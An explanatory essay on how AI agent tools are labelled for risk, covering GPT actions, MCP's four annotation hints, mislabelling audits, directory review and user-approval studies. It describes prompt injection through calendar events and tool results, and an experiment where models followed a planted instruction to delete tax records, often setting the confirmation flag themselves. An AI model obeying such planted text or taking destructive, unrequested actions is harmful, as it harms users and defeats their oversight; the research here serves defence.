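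Every HTTP request has a method, so the default works even for APIs whose providers know nothing about ChatGPT. But it gives the wrong result when a provider uses the wrong method. If a bookshop sent its searches by POST, ChatGPT would ask Ana about each one. A site that still deletes pages through GET would get the "always allow" button. Microsoft 365 Copilot normally follows the same rule, offering "always allow" for GET and withholding it for POST, PATCH, PUT and DELETE.

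The builder of a GPT sets the flag and often tests the GPT, so the builder is the first to tire of confirming actions. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPTs*, a builder whose action sent short texts to their own server asked how to stop ChatGPT from confirming every time. The reply was to set the flag to false. That was probably harmless, but the same advice would also work for an action that spends money.

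### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A provider runs a server that offers one or more tools. The client is the application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant, that runs the model and forwards its calls. Every MCP tool call uses the same kind of message, so a client cannot infer a call's effects from the HTTP method.

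The revision of 26 March 2025 added tool annotations. Apart from a display title, they consist of four optional yes-or-no fields:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and does not only add to them | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
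| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites or other companies' services | true |

MCP's destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. Its open-world hint covers whether a tool may interact with outside entities, and is unrelated to OWL's open-world assumption. A web search tool is open-world in this sense, and a tool that stores notes on the user's computer is not. What counts as outside depends on where the server runs, and can mean outside the computer or outside the company's network.

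If a provider sets none of the hints, a client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy something, cannot safely be repeated and reaches outside. This differs from how programs treated silence in the older languages:

| Description | What the provider left out | What a program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS operator | An effect | The change does not happen |
| OWL-S | An effect | The change may or may not happen |
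| WSDL 2.0 | The safety flag | Nothing |
| GPT actions | The consequential flag | A GET call can be waved through, and any other call needs confirmation |
| MCP | All four hints | The call may do damage |

MCP's default is consistent with the open-world reading of OWL. A missing hint leaves the facts unknown, and destructiveHint means only that a tool *may* destroy something, which is hard to rule out for a tool nobody has described. The default adds an instruction about what to do while the facts are unknown, and OWL-S had no such instruction.

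The cautious default gives the provider of a harmless tool a reason to label it. A client that follows the default treats an unlabelled price lookup as no safer than an unlabelled delete command, and will ask the user before running the lookup until its provider sets readOnlyHint. A provider who wrote an OWL-S description in 2007 could expect no comparable benefit.

However, the default covers only the four properties that the hints describe. The provider of the postal code service described earlier, which sells a record of each search to an advertiser, could set readOnlyHint to true and argue that a lookup modifies nothing in the tool's environment. A client would then treat the call as harmless, and no default would apply because nothing is missing.

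### The bookseller in four hints

The bookseller's tool might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
tool buy_book
    description        Buys a book and charges the buyer's card.
    input              book, card
    readOnlyHint       false
    destructiveHint    false
    idempotentHint     false
    openWorldHint      true
```

The sale changes things, so the tool is not read-only. Calling it twice buys two copies, so it is not idempotent. It charges a card through a bank, so it deals with outside parties.

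The destructive hint is the hard one to set for a purchase. A purchase adds an order to the shop's records without deleting or overwriting anything, and the makers of Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for MCP servers, label their example of a tool that creates a record as non-destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so by its definition the hint should be true. Two honest booksellers could therefore label the same sale differently, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would let one of them charge Ana's card without asking her.

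A more careful client would ask about every tool that is not marked read-only. It could then show Ana the tool's name, its description and the inputs, but the hints would add very little. The OWL-S and WSMO versions of the same sale contained most of what she would want to know:

| Ana's question | OWL-S and WSMO | The four hints |
|---|---|---|
| What will the shop charge? | The price, in a formula | No field for money |
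| Whose card pays? | The card in the effect is the card in the input | No link between inputs and effects |
| On what condition? | OWL-S: a sale if the credit covers the price, otherwise a refusal. WSMO: the effect follows if the card is valid and has enough money | One set of hints for every outcome |
| What does she get? | Ownership of the book | No field |
| Can she undo it? | No field, but a program could search for a refund service whose effects reverse the sale | No field, and "non-destructive" does not promise a refund |

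Even a single word, Schema.org's BuyAction, is enough for a program to tell that the user will spend money. OpenAI's flag would also cover the purchase, since OpenAI gives paying for a hotel room as an example. MCP's hints mark whether a change destroys something, but that describes a payment poorly.

The missing price matters most when an assistant makes several calls. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an assistant booking a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. The assistant cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. A planner with an effect formula for each booking could have added up the prices beforehand, as Ana's software did with the book and the parcel, but the hints contain no prices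 to add.

Trofimov and Novikov also examine what happens when a connection drops during a payment. The idempotent hint, if false, tells Ana's software not to send the order again, and then gives it no help with the choice that remains. If the software assumes the sale went through, Ben's present may never arrive. If it asks for a refund, the shop may refund a sale that never took place. The software needs some way to ask the shop what happened, and MCP's hints cannot express whether one exists. (OWL-S had no vocabulary for this either.)

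Trofimov and Novikov list eight kinds of failure and the capability a tool would need to prevent each one. These capabilities include recognising a repeated request, reporting an outcome, undoing an action, and holding an action back until the rest of a plan is settled. MCP's hints cover only the handling of repeated requests, and only partly. The idempotent hint marks a call as safe to repeat, but if a tool recognises repeats by a unique key, it can declare that key only as an ordinary input. A provider can explain all of this in the tool's description, but a client then has to learn it separately for every tool.

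### What a hint is worth

The hints come from the provider, who may be careless or dishonest. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, recounts how contributors argued about this when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title.

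As a compromise, the contributors called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and left each client to decide how much weight to give them. The official reference for C# programmers, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. The definition of WSDL 2.0's safety flag contains no such warning.

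The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client could reasonably believe an unknown provider that labels its own tool destructive, because a provider has little reason to make its tool look dangerous. But a client that follows the defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so the label adds no information. The only values that change such a client's behaviour are "read-only", "non-destructive", "idempotent" and "closed-world". Each is a claim that the tool is less risky than the default, and a dishonest provider would make the same claims.

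So the hints are most useful when the client has another reason to trust the provider, for example when one company runs both the server and the client. The post acknowledges this and recommends that people who need a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data use network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage a program can do.

They also propose questions for judging new labels, including what a client would do differently on seeing the label, whether the label is useful without trust, and whether its value depends on its being true. If its value does depend on that, the proposer wants a contract and should look for a way to enforce it. By that standard, readOnlyHint would struggle to be accepted today, because its main use is to let a client skip the confirmation, which makes sense only if the hint is true.

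### Proposals for more labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or something similar. Three would each add a single hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. The other two are broader. One of them, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI after they ran into gaps while using MCP in their products.

Much of this work responds to a danger that no label on a single tool can show. Simon Willison, who had argued about GET links in 2005, calls it the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is open to data theft if it can read private data, receives text from strangers, and can send information out. Language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an email, so a stranger can plant a command to find private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated this using a Google Calendar event with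 a malicious description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

The risk of a tool that searches Ana's email therefore depends on her other tools. Similarly, the airline could not have listed the most important consequence of McIlraith's flight from Toronto. With suitable labels, though, a client could consider the tools' effects together. After reading text from a stranger, it could ask Ana before making any call that sends information out.

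Proposal 1913, from GitHub and OpenAI, would supply some of those labels. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft wrote trial software for it, which he described under the username kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. A server could declare how sensitive the data is (medical, personal, financial or passwords), where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call is. In the bookseller's case, the labels might cover the advertiser who receives Ana's address, if the shop chose to declare it. The labels would use fixed categories, which are easier to write than OWL-S formulas but far less precise.

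Another proposal, *SEP-1862* by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), deals with tools that do different things depending on their inputs. Morrow's example is a tool that can read, write or delete files. It has only one set of hints, which has to describe the worst case, so the provider must mark it destructive and clients ask for confirmation even when the model only wants to read. Morrow proposed letting a client send the intended inputs to the server before making the call. The server would reply with hints for that call, such as "read-only" if the action is "read".

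OWL-S 1.1 handled such cases with conditional results, in which the provider publishes the conditions and the client evaluates them. Under Morrow's proposal, the server does not publish the conditions and answers one case at a time. The provider does not have to write logic, but the client has to reveal the inputs to find out whether the call is harmless, even if its concern is about revealing an input such as Ana's address.

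### What has been decided since

None of these proposals has become part of the protocol. Morrow's had no sponsor, the maintainer who must take responsibility for a proposal, from November 2025 until the end of January 2026, and an automated message later reported that the sponsor had been inactive for 18 days. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the revision of 28 July 2026, lists major changes to how clients and servers communicate but none to the tool annotations. Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October 2026, does not include a new annotation either.

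Contributors set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI lead it, and its other members come from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The group can only make recommendations. Its open questions include whether hints should vary from call to call, whether a tool's results should also carry labels, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a larger vocabulary. A later copy of the page has the same questions and lists no recommendations.

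Progress on labels for the risks of tools may remain slow. They are not among the priorities in the roadmap by Model Context Protocol (2026), which was updated on 16 November and plans the next revision for 30 March 2027. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. Those already open, such as Morrow's, now need the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review, and the backing of an interest group is not enough. The roadmap does mention another kind of annotation, which marks the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. Most developers have not adopted these annotations, and the maintainers may drop them if they prove not to be useful.

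The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of hints small, which is understandable given what happened to OWL-S. But the four hints were chosen before anyone had much experience of assistants combining tools from many providers, and the requests for more hints come from people who have since gained that experience.

### How many tools carry labels

Two studies in 2026 counted annotations on servers in MCP's official registry. Both asked running servers for their list of tools but did not call the tools.

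Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot on 27 July and contacted all 9,234 servers that the registry listed as reachable over the internet. Just over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of these, 74 per cent had at least one of the four hints and 62 per cent had all four.

Those figures depend heavily on one publisher, which runs 1,274 of the servers and offers 45 per cent of the tools. Every one of its tools has all four hints. Among other publishers' tools, 53 per cent have at least one hint and 30 per cent have all four. The large publisher's most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 40 per cent of all tools but only 7 per cent of other publishers' tools. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, the presence of a hint is therefore weak evidence that anybody chose it.

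In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random in August from 7,258 that run on the user's own computer. He tried to start each one once, without repairing any. Of these, 195 ran, and 150 of the others failed before the first exchange of messages. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 59 per cent had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none.

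This pattern suggests that developers, or their software, make one decision for the whole server. The labels can still differ between tools. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, 77 per cent of servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of hints.

Afsar also ran the test on 24 well-known servers that he had picked by hand, and 42 per cent of their tools lacked annotations. A selected sample can therefore make annotations look much more common than they are. MCP's maintainers publish a server called Everything as a model for developers, and until May 2026 only one of its 18 tools had annotations. Ola Hungerford, a member of the interest group, added the rest in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), 14 months after the protocol introduced annotations.

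Across the two counts, excluding the dominant publisher, about half of the tools have some label, whereas Klusch and Zhing found only 65 semantic descriptions in 2007. The small effort of ticking four boxes cannot fully explain the difference, because providers ignored SAWSDL's single attribute, which also took little effort to add.

Most of the labels are reassurances. Trofimov and Novikov found destructiveHint on 66 per cent of all tools, but usually next to a claim that the tool is read-only, in which case the hint does not apply. Only 13 per cent of tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3 per cent, or about 3,000 tools, were marked as destructive. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes these two figures.

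### How many labels are wrong

Neither count can show whether the labels are true, because that requires looking at what the tools do. Yao and colleagues came closest by reading source code. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged about 2,000 as possibly destructive based on their names, descriptions, annotations and code. Two AI models from different companies then independently examined 366 of the flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive under the paper's definition.

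After the results were weighted to represent the registry, about 5 per cent of the flagged destructive tools claimed to be read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step in the server. But the program missed many destructive tools. When the researchers listed all the tools in 40 of the repositories, they found it had flagged only 54 of 319. Including the missed tools raises the share with a reassuring label to at least 10.6 per cent.

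By the same estimate, 20 per cent of destructive tools (margin 6 to 44) had a destructive label as their only safeguard, and 70 per cent had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step. Most of that 70 per cent had no labels at all, which was not misleading because MCP treats unlabelled tools as potentially destructive. The main danger is the smaller group labelled as safe, because a client that follows the rules will not ask the user to confirm before running them.

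Some of those reassuring labels are correct by MCP's definition. A tool that sends an email or pays a bill adds something without overwriting anything, so its provider can mark it non-destructive in good faith, though Yao and colleagues count it as destructive. A tool that deletes files and claims to be read-only is mislabelled by any definition. The 10.6 per cent includes both kinds, so it is an upper estimate of dishonest or careless labelling among the tools it covers, and a fairer estimate of how often a user would go unwarned.

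The AI models also erred towards caution. Two people checked 60 of the tools and were sure whether 56 of them were destructive. They disagreed with the models on 5 of those 56, and each time the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people thought reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

Missing labels on harmless tools also lead to unnecessary approval requests. Yao and colleagues calculated how often 25 popular applications would ask the user for approval if they all followed MCP's default and asked about every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. For tools that the program had flagged but that proved harmless, the applications would ask in 83 per cent of cases, up from 33 per cent. Users who have to approve that many harmless calls may well stop reading the requests.

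## Which causes of the earlier failure still apply to agent tools

Those 25 applications would interrupt their users that often only if they followed MCP's defaults, and most of them ignore the hints altogether. Hardly any program read OWL-S descriptions either, which was one of several reasons why providers did not write them. Some of those reasons no longer apply to agent tools, and others apply in a different form:

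| Reason for low adoption | Service descriptions in the 2000s | Labels on agent tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program used them | Almost none outside research | Some leading assistants do, most open-source programs do not |
| Providers gained nothing | True until other providers joined in | OpenAI and Anthropic require labels for their directories |
| Writing took effort and skill | Specialists wrote formulas by hand | Four yes-or-no fields, and models can draft richer descriptions |
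| Documentation was enough | Programmers read it | Models read it too |
| Companies knew their partners | Contracts covered the rest | Users still choose which servers to connect |
| No shared vocabulary | Rival logics and ontologies | One vocabulary, whose words people read differently |
| Nobody could check the statements | Few readers, so little harm | Programs can check some of them, if they can get the code |

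### Programs that act on the labels

Yao and colleagues traced through the source code of 41 popular open-source programs to find what each does by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. Twenty-five were applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. Thirty-two of the 41, including every SDK, have no approval step. Seven ask the user, and in the coding assistant Qwen Code, another language model decides whether to approve the call.

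In two of the 41 programs, the hints affect whether the user is asked for approval. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks before MCP calls but skips tools marked read-only. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding assistant, asks unless a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. Codex would ask Ana before the purchase because the bookseller's tool is marked open-world. In the 32 programs without an approval step, the purchase would go through regardless of the hints.

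Commercial products seem more likely to require human approval for destructive calls. When Yao and colleagues paired their sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, the call needed no approval in 61 per cent of pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered that to 47.5 per cent, the figure expected if all seven require approval for every such call. Yao and colleagues assessed these seven from documentation alone.

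Anthropic tells developers that the hints set the permissions in its assistant, Claude. Claude can run tools marked read-only without a confirmation for each call, but always prompts the user for tools marked destructive. According to MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, ChatGPT's developer mode shows a "READ" or "WRITE" badge based on readOnlyHint, defaulting to "WRITE" if the hint is missing.

A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog reported that no client let users filter tools by their annotations. The closest feature in use was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17 per cent of its users had turned on. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies deploying MCP internally want additional labels.

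Little seems to have changed since then. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an April 2026 post on an independent blog about Codex, describes settings that make an app's destructive or open-world tools unavailable. These settings are a kind of filter, but the user has to write them into a configuration file. As the post describes it, the block applies to tools that advertise the hint, so a provider could avoid it by setting destructiveHint to false.

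The audit by Yao and colleagues, published in November, suggests why so many calls go unchecked. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to add one, but it is off unless the application's developer turns it on. Some server developers leave approval to the client. The maintainers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

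Even so, some applications do read the labels, whereas almost no software read SAWSDL annotations. If every application asked for confirmation before using any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the 61 per cent would fall to about 5, but users would face the many needless questions already described. Yao and colleagues also tried having every application pass on confirmation requests from the server, which does not involve labels. That lowered the figure only to 57 per cent, because most servers never send such requests.

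### Directories that turn unlabelled tools away

The companies behind the two best-known assistants also run directories where users find tools, and both require labels for entry. Anthropic's directory policy requires all applicable annotations. Anthropic's help page *What is MCP?* attributes 30 per cent of rejections to missing annotations and says that omitting them leads to immediate rejection. OpenAI requires correct values for readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint, and says that incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection.

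OpenAI asks for reasons as well. In *MCP submission blocked*, a thread on its forum, a developer describes a form that requires a justification for every hint on every tool and would not let them continue even after they had filled everything in. A rejection quoted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* said that one or more annotations did not match the tool's behaviour, and asked for an explanation based on what the tool does. OpenAI's form therefore makes developers consider the question that Connolly could only hope the designers of WSDL operations would ask themselves.

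Providers evidently comply when a description is required. Afsar found no fatal error in the input schemas of the tools he collected, although most of those tools had no annotations. A model needs the schema to call the tool, and the protocol requires one. Annotations are optional, and they often make no difference for a server outside the directories.

Anthropic has also dealt with the problem behind Morrow's proposal without changing the protocol. It rejects any tool that mixes safe and unsafe HTTP methods, so the provider has to split it. Each part can then carry a label that is right for every call. This is simpler than asking a server to label each call in advance, but it gives the model more tools to choose from.

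The directories look much like the "service parks" that Petrie and Bussler expected in 2008. As in Gmail, the company that reads the labels also decides who may supply them.

Providers can still avoid directory review. Users can add a server to Claude as a custom connector without any review, and VS Code connects to servers that no directory lists. Review can also be slow and unclear for those who submit. A developer in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* reported a fourth rejection, after waiting one to two weeks each time, and complained that reviewers had flagged an annotation without saying which one. If that experience is common, some providers will presumably choose whichever annotation values pass review.

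### Descriptions written by models

Filling in four yes-or-no fields takes a provider almost no effort, so the effort of writing matters only for richer descriptions. Those still took considerable effort in 2024. *Toward a Method to Generate Capability Ontologies from Natural Language Descriptions* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and colleagues, 2024) describes modelling machine functions in ontologies as a manual, error-prone task that needs expertise. In its method, a language model writes the ontology from a plain-language description, and a person reviews and corrects it.

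The tests closest to labelling ask a model to sort tools by consequence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a model to classify each tool from its name, description and input schema, with categories that include reading, deleting, sending and spending. On 100 tools the model had not seen, its labels matched people's on the main action for 90 per cent and on the complete set of actions for 69 per cent. Yan picked many of these tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so an average tool should be easier to classify.

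Yan then simulated a user who forbids one category of action. The program let through 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category and stopped 4 per cent of the others. When the model classified ten difficult tools again, it gave five of them different action labels. Yan concluded that the method works but is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified 177,000 MCP tools by whether they only observe or also act, and reports a similar level of agreement with people, 81 per cent.

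Access to source code helps with labelling, which the critics of the WSDL safety flag had not expected. Yao and colleagues had two models label tools from the tools' source code, and the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89 per cent of cases.

Formal logic is harder for models, though much easier than it was for practitioners in 2007. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent of them correctly into PDDL, the planning language. WSMO's designers had meant customers to choose goals from menus because writing them in logic was too hard for them. Describing an action is harder than stating a goal. *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025) reports that one model wrote no valid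 planning files until it received documentation for the language, after which over 80 per cent had the right meaning. Every model did much worse on harder problems. Documentation mostly fixed the syntax, while getting the meaning right depended on how well the model could reason about the situation.

In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) tested how well several models could infer a tool's whole contract, meaning the facts it requires, the facts it produces and a risk level of low, medium or high. They invented 100 tools with known contracts and gave the models increasing amounts of evidence. Each of the first two columns in the table combines the share of listed facts that were right with the share of right facts that were listed, and 1 is perfect. The other two columns give shares of tools.

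| What the model was given | Required facts | Produced facts | Risk level | Whole contract exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| The same and the schemas | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| The same and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The schemas are nearly enough to determine what a tool requires, but the extra text made the models slightly worse at identifying what a tool produces. For example, they inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the next tool in the sequence needed one event's identifier. Records of actual runs, showing the known facts before and after each call, fixed most of these errors. With both documentation and records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on required facts and 0.98 on produced ones.

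These results suggest that machines can now write some of the preconditions and effects that providers would not. However, a contract here can only add facts, as in RESTdesc, and many of those facts are pieces of information that the agent now has, such as an event's identifier, which OWL-S would treat as an output. The part of the contract closest to a consequence label is the risk level, which the models got right about two times in three, however much documentation they had. Suresh Babu and Iyer advise people to review these labels in particular, because the risk of an action depends on the user's intentions and permissions. Their tools were also synthetic, and the vocabulary of facts was fixed in advance, so the models did not have to develop a vocabulary, a problem on which the ontology builders had spent years.

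### Choosing tools from prose

The old languages were mainly for finding and combining services, which agents now do from names and descriptions in English. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) observes that MCP standardises how programs communicate and the form of their messages but intentionally leaves their meaning largely unspecified. W3C's architects had expected more and more of the meaning to move into machine-readable descriptions, but machines learned to use descriptions written for people.

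Axel Polleres, one of the researchers who submitted WSMO to W3C, compares the two periods with Bauer and colleagues in *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (2026). They attribute the low adoption of semantic services partly to the effort of writing formal descriptions, and accept that language models have automated discovery, composition and mediation to a degree that wasn't possible before. But they have reservations about control, because it is hard to find out why a model chose one of several similar tools. And if a model misunderstands how one tool's terms relate to another's, there is no explicit mapping to inspect and correct, as there would have been with a WSMO mediator.

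They also point out that discovery is easy at present because MCP agents normally work with a fixed set of tools, from servers that the user or the user's company has already chosen. According to the March post, most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. Companies in the 2000s likewise preferred partners they knew, so they had little use for descriptions meant to introduce unfamiliar ones. Warnings are still useful, though, because Ana may trust her bookshop and still want to know when it is about to charge her.

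### The case for formal contracts

Some researchers think agents need preconditions and effects. Suresh Babu and Iyer had agents running on four models attempt 102 tasks involving calendars, email and documents. When the agents could see all 100 tools, they completed 78 per cent of the tasks. When a filter used each tool's contract to show only tools whose required facts were available and whose products led towards the goal, they completed 99 per cent with hand-written contracts and 98 per cent with inferred ones.

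The filter showed the model one tool at each step, so it did the planning, much as SHOP2 did, and the model only had to fill in the inputs. The tools included near-duplicates and other decoys, and the models were not the strongest of 2026, which probably widened the gap. The result still shows that a planner with accurate effect descriptions can beat a model reading prose descriptions, at least when the tools are deliberately confusing.

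Two other systems use contracts to stop wrong calls. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a precondition, which the program checks against the current state before the call, and a postcondition, which it checks against the result. If the result fails the check, the program records nothing, sets the tool aside and tries the next candidate. This is sensible for lookups but could be expensive for purchases, because the tool has already run by the time the check fails. If the first bookshop charged Ana but returned a garbled receipt, the algorithm as published would go on to the second bookshop, where she could be charged again.

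*Soteria* (2026) checks the whole sequence of calls. Let *σ* be the sequence, in which the agent calls tool *a*ᵢ with inputs *x*ᵢ, let Φ be a set of rules, and let *P* be the precondition of each tool. The sequence conforms if

*σ* ⊨ *φ* for every rule *φ* in Φ, and *P*ₐᵢ(*x*ᵢ) holds for every call *i*.

One rule requires an agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. A language model cannot bypass a check that enforces this rule, but it may ignore a prompt telling it to be careful. The check does not prevent consequences that no rule covers.

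An agent's operator can write rules like these for the tools the agent uses, so the method avoids the obstacle that defeated OWL-S, which was its dependence on thousands of providers publishing logic. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same pattern in the systems they reviewed. Each system attaches its own notes to tools, such as which calls it can repeat or undo, because the shared interface does not include this information.

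They would rather have providers declare these properties in a form that every client could reuse. Much of what they want is operations that a client can call, such as a price quote, a reservation that expires by itself, and a way to check whether an earlier request went through. The last of these would settle the interrupted payment described earlier, which a formula in a file could not do because the missing fact is in the provider's records. MCP has supplied part of this since November 2025 through an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the client a reference for checking on a call. But the reply containing the reference can also get lost.

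Trofimov and Novikov also want declarations to distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. OWL-S had no way to express this distinction. A client that relies on a refund service nobody has tried faces the same risk as a planner that relied on an unverified effect.

### Warnings that people wave through

Agents that act on prose need warnings more than the planners of 2004 did, because prose can come from anyone. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, a user asked an agent to list some notes and delete the one titled "old draft". The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Four of the five inexpensive models they tested followed it in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. On some servers, the tool deleted notes only if the call included a confirmation flag, but the models often set the flag themselves, even when the planted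 text did not mention it.

So a person has to be asked. To study how people respond, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Yan had assigned the actions to these categories by hand, so no label was wrong.

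The group with rules stopped 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that judged every action and 54 per cent in the group with the model. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, while the group that judged every action approved 40 per cent. All 31 people who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport agreed.

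It is not clear why the rules made people more lenient. Participants may have assumed that any action their own rules had let through was acceptable. The size of the difference is uncertain because the session was short, no real money was at stake, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. But even the strictest group let four in ten through. Correct, consistently applied labels do not by themselves give users much protection if they lead only to a question. The "never" rules, which participants chose 16 times, did block every action they covered.

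### One vocabulary, several readings

MCP's hints avoided the dispute over logic that divided OWL-S, WSMO and SWSF, because a yes-or-no field needs no logic. But people disagree about which actions the words cover. Anthropic's directory goes beyond MCP's definition of a destructive tool and requires the label on tools that "modify or delete data", which seems to include a harmless edit and perhaps the bookseller's new order.

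The other hints have the same difficulty. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* explains that the company, which sells software to sales teams, sets openWorldHint to true on all its tools because they reach its own servers. If every provider did this, nearly every remote tool would have the hint set to true, and clients could not use it to identify the tools that handle text from strangers. In the forum thread *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer whose app OpenAI had rejected twice asked about a tool that creates a checkout link. Another member advised marking it read-only, arguing that it changes no data. OpenAI's rule is that a read-only tool changes nothing outside the conversation, and creating a checkout page arguably breaks that rule.

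These disputes take far less work to resolve than the old ones. A directory's owner can settle what a label means for its own users by rejecting the alternatives, without anyone rewriting a reasoner. But a provider has to satisfy several owners with one set of hints.

Agreement on labels does not depend on a small vocabulary. Three people who labelled 120 tools for Yan used about ten kinds of action, including spending money, as well as labels for sensitive data and for effects on other people. They worked from written definitions, and their agreement was 0.88 or 0.89 throughout, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) could probably add a label for payments without reviving the quarrel over ontologies, provided they defined it carefully. But they lack a common plan. According to the charter MCP published for its interest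 group, there are six separate proposals for changing the annotations, and the proposals lack a coherent perspective.

### Statements that outsiders cannot check

In the 2000s hardly anyone measured whether service descriptions were true, because there were so few. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, have done it for MCP tools, comparing each tool's description with its code. They treat a description as faulty if it misstates the tool's function, or if the tool has any effect that the description leaves out. With Ψ for a set of effects, the second condition is that

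Ψ(code) ⊆ Ψ(description).

This test assumes that the description is complete, but OWL-S lists of effects were never presented as complete. One illustration of the test is a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service.

Their checker collects the code that a tool can reach and asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third query decides. Among 17,030 tools with descriptions, from Python servers, it found 1,907 (11 per cent) that were inconsistent. Most of these descriptions were wrong about what the tool is for, often because they included features that the code did not have. In about a quarter of the inconsistent tools, roughly 470 or 3 per cent of those examined, the main fault was an undeclared effect.

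To test the checker, people examined 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. It had wrongly flagged eight and wrongly passed five, which gives the reported precision of 96 per cent and recall of 97 per cent. But the checker had passed about 15,000 tools in all, and if it was wrong about the same proportion of them, it missed nearly 400 inconsistent ones. Its recall over the whole collection would then be about 83 per cent, and the true share of inconsistent tools about 13 per cent.

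A directory could run such a check on every submission, as Shi and colleagues recommend, but the check needs the code. Of the 18,688 servers that Trofimov and Novikov found in MCP's official registry, about half run only as software on the user's computer, where a program can inspect them. The rest offer an internet address, and the client receives only their responses. Even if the provider of such a server publishes its code, the client cannot verify that the server is running the published version.

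Labels that a model derives from the description also omit whatever the provider left out. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, not deliberately misleading ones.

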